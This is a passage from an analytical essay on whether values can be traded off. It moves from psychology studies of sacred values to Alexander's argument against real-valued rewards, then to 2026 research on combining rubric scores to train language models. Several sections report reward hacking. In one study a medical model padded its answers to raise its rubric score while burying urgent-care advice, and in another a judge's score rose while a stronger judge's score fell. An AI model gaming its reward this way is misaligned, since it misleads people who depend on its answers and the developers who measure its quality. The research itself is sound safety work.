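Many people say they would never trade certain things, such as a life, a holy place or a species, for any amount of money. Psychologists call these *sacred* or *protected values*. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) asked people to judge a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend a million dollars on saving a young boy or on the hospital's other needs. People thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the boy, so they seemed to object to the weighing itself.

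Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) described possible peace deals to Israeli settlers and Palestinians. Among people who regarded the land or the right of return as sacred, adding money to a deal that required giving it up increased anger and support for violence. An additive reward can't explain this if money has a positive value.

But the same people objected less if the other side also made a painful symbolic concession, so such a concession could make up for part of the loss, though money could not. Offering money may also make the deal seem like a sale instead of a compromise, so people may be judging a different outcome rather than placing one value infinitely above another.

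Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000) found that many people who had called a value absolute changed their minds after looking for counterexamples. Many also accepted a trade when the harm was small enough or unlikely enough. Someone who will accept a tiny chance of a harm for an ordinary benefit may put a large penalty on that harm, but doesn't give avoiding it lexical priority over the benefit.

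Everyday behaviour supports the same conclusion. People drive to a shop to save a few pounds, although each trip carries some chance of killing someone. The manager herself puts pedestrians at some risk by sending a robot onto a public pavement. People may make these choices without considering the risk, and might decide differently if they did. On balance, though, the evidence suggests that most refusals express very high exchange rates or a rule against discussing a price, rather than a strict lexical order.

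No finite set of refusals can prove that a manager gives avoiding injuries lexical priority over parcels. If she refuses a one-in-a-thousand chance of injury in exchange for a million extra parcels, she may have that priority, or she may value avoiding an injury at more than a billion parcels. A single accepted trade can rule the priority out. If she accepts a one-in-a-million risk for one extra parcel but refuses a one-in-100,000 risk, and nothing else differs, avoiding an injury is worth between 100,000 and 1,000,000 parcels to her. A designer can use a penalty in that range.

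### Alexander's argument against real-valued rewards

Alexander uses priorities of this kind to argue that traditional reinforcement learning can't lead to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system with at least the general abilities of a human being, because rewards are real numbers. He reasons that an AGI should be able to attempt any task a person can understand, including tasks whose values real numbers can't measure.

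In one of Alexander's examples, a robotic surgeon could perform any of an endless series of bad procedures, each significantly worse than the one before, but all significantly better than killing the patient. He counts a measure as accurate only if there is some fixed gap r such that one item is significantly worse than another exactly when its number is lower by at least r. Each procedure must then score at least r below the previous one, so the scores eventually fall below any number we could have given to the patient's death.

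The proof is correct, but it depends on the fixed gap. Scores of 0, −1/2, −2/3, −3/4 and so on keep falling but never reach −1, which can be the score for death, so they preserve the order, as n/(n + 1) did for parcels. Alexander notes that any such scores must get closer and closer together. Scores can therefore still represent the order, as long as they don't have to keep the fixed gap his theorem assumes.

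The manager's preferences over gambles determine whether each parcel must add the same utility. If she is indifferent between one parcel for certain and an even chance of two or none, and the same holds for every further parcel, the gaps in utility must be equal. An injury that no number of parcels can make up for then has no finite utility. But if the first parcel adds 1/2 and each later one adds half as much as the last, any number of parcels adds less than 1 in total, so an injury that always lowers utility by 2 outweighs them. She would never accept a certain injury for the sake of deliveries, but she would accept a small enough chance of one for a single parcel. Her preferences satisfy continuity, and real numbers represent them. Expressing her utility as a reward per step requires a record of how many parcels have arrived. A discount factor can't replace that record, because it would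 also shrink the penalty for a later injury.

Alexander also argues against replacing infinite rewards with large finite ones. Suppose a red button always gives a reward of 1, and a blue button gives an infinite reward on the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th presses, and so on. If we replace the infinite reward with 1,000,000, the agent will eventually have to press the blue button more than a million times to get the next reward, and pressing the red button that many times would give more. Raising the finite reward as the waits get longer would fix this, but Alexander objects that the designer would then be building the right answer into the reward.

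The example shows that no fixed number can replace an infinite one when the ordinary rewards weighed against it can grow without limit. This problem does not arise at a depot where a round has a fixed length and deliveries can differ by at most 100.

The weakest step in Alexander's argument is the one from rewards to intelligence. A system can learn to reason about infinite values without receiving them as rewards, just as a student can learn the arithmetic of infinite numbers from a course graded with ordinary marks. The argument does support a narrower claim. If a designer has priorities that no exchange rate can express, and wants every difference in spacing to count, a single real-valued reward will misstate those priorities.

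He suggests two remedies. One is to use number systems that contain infinite and infinitely small quantities. The simplest he considers, formal Laurent series, compares two numbers by the first coefficient in which they differ, which is a lexicographic comparison like Hausner's. The other is to train agents on people's preferences instead of numerical rewards. This doesn't avoid the problem if the program turns the preferences back into a single score, as the Bradley–Terry model does.

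## Adding up checklist scores to train language models

Developers train language models on many tasks where no program can check the answer, such as giving medical advice. They often write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, and have a second language model, the *judge*, mark each answer against every criterion. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual reward as a weighted sum:

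reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Here s₁ is the answer's score on the first criterion, often 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and w₁ is that criterion's weight.

This formula adds over criteria rather than over steps, as in earlier sections, but the same conditions apply. The value of meeting one criterion can't depend on which others the answer meets, and the criteria need a common unit. Whoever writes the rubric must also accept trade-offs between criteria, because meeting enough minor criteria can make up for failing a major one unless the major one's weight exceeds all of theirs combined.

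The weights are supposed to provide that unit, but experts don't always set them well. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compares the weights in expert-written rubrics with a five-member panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, the weights tended to give more credit for less necessary criteria.

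Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, instead ask a language model which criterion in each pair matters more. They assume the more important one should have α times the weight of the other, with the same α for every pair, and calculate the weights that best fit these ratios. These weights predicted human preferences between answers better than equal weights did. But the comparisons only rank the criteria, so how much the weights differ depends on α. If three criteria have a clear order of importance, α = 2 gives weights of 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, so the two lesser criteria together outweigh the most important one. With α = 3, the weights are 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14, and the most important criterion outweighs the other two combined.

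### Making up for a missed critical criterion

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests what happens when easy criteria can compensate for a critical one. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to answer medical questions, using a weighted sum as the reward. They then measured *coverage*, the model's score on criteria written for each question, like those used in training. They also measured *appropriateness*, its score on criteria that doctors had agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care.

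Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in text. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of comparisons.

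The researchers explain this by how hard each criterion is to meet. When scores are added up, a reminder to drink water can raise the total as much as a correct decision about urgency, and is much easier to produce. The researchers checked this incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

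The researchers then trained the model again with other changes. Making the answers 42% shorter left appropriateness at 27.1, and changing the weights left it at 25.3. Changing how they combined the criteria helped more. Appropriateness rose to 34.9 when they put the same criteria into groups and gave credit only if an answer met every criterion in a group. It rose to 36.7 when the judge read the whole list and gave a single score. The paper's own method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as one description and adds a *failure clause*, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. With ProRubric, appropriateness reached 36.8 and coverage was 35.0.

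This is good evidence that the sum does harm here, but none of the alternatives recovered even half of the 28 points lost. The paper attributes the remaining loss to addition between groups, which still rewards extra material. That can't be the whole explanation, because appropriateness was 36.9 even when every criterion was in a single group, which leaves nothing to add. The criteria may also reward long answers too much. The sum doesn't always do harm, since training with it raised appropriateness by 16 points in writing tasks.

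### A gate and a grouped rule

Suppose a customer writes to the depot that its robot has just knocked down her neighbour, and a language model replies. The rubric for the reply has six criteria, each worth one point. Two concern the neighbour. The reply should tell the customer to call an ambulance and not to move the injured woman. The other four concern the depot. The reply should explain how to switch off the robot, say whom to call, give a case number, and explain how to claim compensation.

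| Reply | Call an ambulance | Don't move her | Depot criteria met | Plain sum | Gate | Grouped rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | 3 of 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Yes | No | 2 of 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | Yes | Yes | 0 of 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Reply A has the highest plain sum, although it never mentions an ambulance. A *gate* sets the reward to zero if a reply fails an essential criterion, here the ambulance, and otherwise leaves the sum unchanged. B scores highest with the gate. The grouped rule counts the points for the neighbour only if the reply meets both neighbour criteria, and the points for the depot only if it meets all four. C scores highest under this rule.

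Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a gate to train a model that answers questions about images. The reward is zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. Otherwise it is the weighted sum of the criterion scores, with a separate penalty for faults such as endless repetition.

A gate represents the preference that extras have value only once the essentials are in place. Adding a case number improves B but not A. This breaks preferential independence, as in the example of the table that came in two boxes, so no sum over the six criteria can represent the preference.

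However, a gate doesn't give the ambulance lexical priority. A model that omits the ambulance in 1% of replies and earns all 6 points in the rest averages 5.94, which is higher than the score of a model that always mentions the ambulance and earns 5.

In Yu and colleagues' version, whether an answer passes the gate can also depend on the other answers to the same prompt, because they rescale each criterion's scores across that group before applying the gate. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.4, 0.65 and 1 on an essential criterion become 0, 0.42 and 1, so the middle answer fails, although it would have passed with its original score. Their full system averaged 77.7 across 15 benchmarks on one set of training data, compared with 76.4 for a reward that only checked final answers, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate.

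The grouped rule represents a preference for finishing a job. It gives B no more credit than an empty reply, even though B tells the customer to call an ambulance. It also lets success in one group make up for failure in another. A fourth reply that met all the depot criteria and ignored the neighbour would earn 4 points and beat C.

The grouped rule directs training towards the criteria the model meets less often. Suppose the model mentions the ambulance in 20% of replies and the advice not to move her in 90%, independently. Under the plain sum, raising either figure by ten percentage points adds 0.1 to the expected reward. Under the grouped rule, raising the ambulance figure adds 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, while raising the other adds 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04. But many replies tie when a group is hard to complete. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, with every criterion in a single group, all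 the answers in about two-thirds of the sets had the same reward, so the training program had nothing to compare.

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder penalty to train agents that operate software tools. It adds weighted scores for four dimensions: safe tool choice, safe tool inputs, safe replies and helpfulness. Breaking a non-negotiable rule in one dimension lowers only that dimension's score, so helpfulness can still offset part of the loss. One model's average risk score on four safety tests fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, while its accuracy at using tools fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. A sum with penalties can therefore improve safety a great deal, but the designer still accepts a rate of exchange between safety and helpfulness.

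### Adding logarithms of probabilities

An older repair keeps the sum but transforms each score first. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, worked with separate Bradley–Terry scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The zero point of such scores is arbitrary, so they chose a reference answer for each quality and called an answer "good" if people would prefer it to the reference. If r is the answer's score and r₀ the reference's, the transformed score is

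u = ln[1/(1 + e^−(r − r₀))],

which is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good. Adding the logarithms for several qualities gives the logarithm of the product of the probabilities. If the judgements are independent, that product is the probability that the answer is good in every respect.

In their example, one answer has a 90% chance of being good on each of two qualities, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. The original Bradley–Terry scores add up to about 4.39 for both answers, so they tie. Multiplying the chances instead gives 0.81 and 0.45, which ranks the balanced answer higher.

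The transformation also represents diminishing returns. Raising a probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the original score but less than 0.01 to the logarithm, so a model gains little by improving a quality that is already good. Because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, excellence on one quality can offset only a limited amount of failure on another.

This is still an additive rule, and when there are many criteria, high probabilities on most of them can still make up for a low probability on one. An answer with a 90% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria has a product of 0.12. It scores lower than an answer that is certain to meet 19 of them and has only a 20% chance of meeting the twentieth, even if the twentieth is the ambulance criterion. The independence assumption can also fail. If three criteria state the same requirement in different words, and an answer has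 a 50% chance of meeting it, the product is 0.125, although the chance of meeting all three is 0.5.

### Equal weights with unequal influence

A judge can also give graded scores. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) score an answer on each criterion as the logarithm of the judge's probability of answering "Yes" minus the logarithm of its probability of answering "No". A confident yes then scores far higher than a hesitant one. They define a criterion's *gain* as its average score among answers that really meet it minus its average score among answers that don't.

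A criterion's influence on the total is its weight multiplied by its gain, so equally weighted criteria have unequal influence when their gains differ. The gains averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9, when Mistral-7B judged answers from a dataset that records which criteria each answer meets.

Suppose three criteria have gains of 30, 10 and 10. An answer that meets only the first has a total of 30, while an answer that meets only the other two has a total of 20. Fan and colleagues split such a difference into three parts: the difference if every criterion had the average gain, a correction for unequal gains, and leftover noise in the judge's scores. With average gains, the second answer would lead by 16.7. The correction is −26.7, which leaves it 10 behind.

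Mistral-7B's totals ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when the correction favoured the better answer and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one. Some gap is expected because the correction is part of the total. More surprisingly, using the known labels to give every criterion the same gain lowered the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gain enlarges that criterion's noise. An error of 5 points becomes 0.17 on a criterion with a gain of 30, but 0.5 on one with a gain of 10. Giving the criteria a common unit can therefore make the ranking worse if the judge is unreliable on some of them.

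Their own method clips the scores instead. For each prompt, it divides all the scores into a low and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and moves any score outside those two medians to the nearer one. In the example, if the medians are 15 apart and the scores behind the smaller differences lie between them, the gap of 30 shrinks to 15 and the second answer wins by 20 to 15. Clipping limits how much any one criterion can matter, but below that limit an answer still gains when the judge is more confident, even if nobody thinks the answer is better.

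Clipping raised the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 77.2% with Mistral-7B, and from 37.0% to 42.1% with a larger judge on a harder dataset. A model trained with clipped rewards scored 52.2 on a writing benchmark, compared with 45.8 for one trained with unclipped rewards and 43.3 before training. But with equal weights and the larger judge, clipping lowered the share of groups ranked correctly on a separate test set from 81.6% to 81.0%.

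The ranking tests define the correct order of answers by the number of criteria each one meets. They therefore measure how well a method recovers that count, not whether anyone should want the answer with the highest count. Fan and colleagues also conclude that importance weights are unreliable, because the benchmark's official weights lowered accuracy in four of ten settings. But we shouldn't expect weights that reflect importance to reproduce an unweighted count.

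### Counting the same thing twice

Two criteria may measure nearly the same thing. In Yang and colleagues' example about longer hours, an answer that explains the benefits and drawbacks scores lower than a less informative one, because the less informative answer makes a recommendation that satisfies three overlapping criteria.

Researchers disagree about how to handle overlapping criteria. *MatrixReward* (2026) lowers a criterion's weight when its results correlate with those of other criteria across the current answers. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has language models write criteria from several points of view. It deletes only exact duplicates, on the grounds that similar criteria from different points of view may be a sign that something is important.

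Correlation alone doesn't show whether a criterion should be discounted. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports correlations of 0.45 to 0.74 between five criteria that were meant to be distinct, and estimates that they measure two or three underlying factors. Yet each criterion added information about whether a piece of work was acceptable. Punctual couriers may also tend to be careful, but the depot's manager can still want both. Discounting one quality makes sense only if it matters as a sign of the other.

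Overlap also makes a rubric easier to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on medical rubrics and had a stronger judge check its answers to other medical questions. The training judge's score on those answers rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% and then fell. The researchers therefore removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each is dropped independently half the time, all three are dropped only one time in eight, so the researchers also tried dropping similar criteria together.

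Randomly dropping criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by up to 2 points on the medical questions and 7 on scientific ones for the largest model, and dropping similar criteria together helped further. Random dropping makes the sum harder to exploit, but on average it does not change which answers score higher, so the sum still represents the same preference.

### Estimating quality instead of adding points

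Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a method from educational testing. They treat the criteria as signs of a single underlying quality, as exam questions are signs of a student's ability. They object to the sum mainly because answers with different patterns of marks can tie, and because fixed points don't reflect how much each mark reveals about quality.

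Their method, Rubric Response Theory, assumes that an answer of quality z meets a criterion with probability

Φ(a(z − b)),

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. The criterion's difficulty is b, the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting it. Its *discrimination*, a, measures how sharply the probability rises around that point. A program predicts a and b from the wording of the criterion and updates its predictions during training. The reward is the value of z that is most probable given all the marks and a starting assumption that quality is normally distributed around zero.

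For example, suppose two criteria have difficulties of 0 and 2 and discriminations of 1, and the starting distribution has a standard deviation of 1. An answer that meets only the easier criterion gets a reward of about 0.4, and one that meets only the harder criterion gets about 0.6. A sum with equal weights would give both answers the same reward.

Whether a criterion's difficulty affects the order of the rewards depends on the shape of the curve. With a logistic curve it doesn't, and if all criteria also have equal discrimination, the order depends only on the number of criteria met. The data give little basis for choosing between a logistic curve and a normal one. On a measure of how well the fitted model separates criteria an answer meets from those it fails, where 50% is chance, the normal curve scored 87.1% and the logistic curve 86.3%.

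The method represents a preference for whichever answer shows the most quality, and its reward does not depend on the points that experts assign to each criterion. That is reasonable for an exam but risky for a rubric with a critical item. If most replies mention the ambulance and few include a case number, mentioning the ambulance is the easier criterion. The method could then give a higher reward to a reply that has only the case number than to one that mentions only the ambulance.

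The normal curve mostly broke ties. When all discriminations were equal, it gave different scores to the two answers in 83% of the tied pairs in a medical dataset and 39% in a scientific one, and it never ranked an answer above one that met more criteria. Training Qwen3.5-4B with the full method raised the share of criteria it met by 1.7 percentage points compared with the usual weighted sum. For two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each difference comes from one training run per method, and success is again measured by the share of criteria met.

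The method doesn't prevent double counting either. It assumes that once we know an answer's quality, its mark on one criterion doesn't help us predict its mark on another. Two criteria with nearly the same wording break this assumption, but the method still counts them as separate evidence. Yazdani and colleagues found this leftover dependence mainly among criteria with similar wording, so a designer would still have to find and merge the duplicates.
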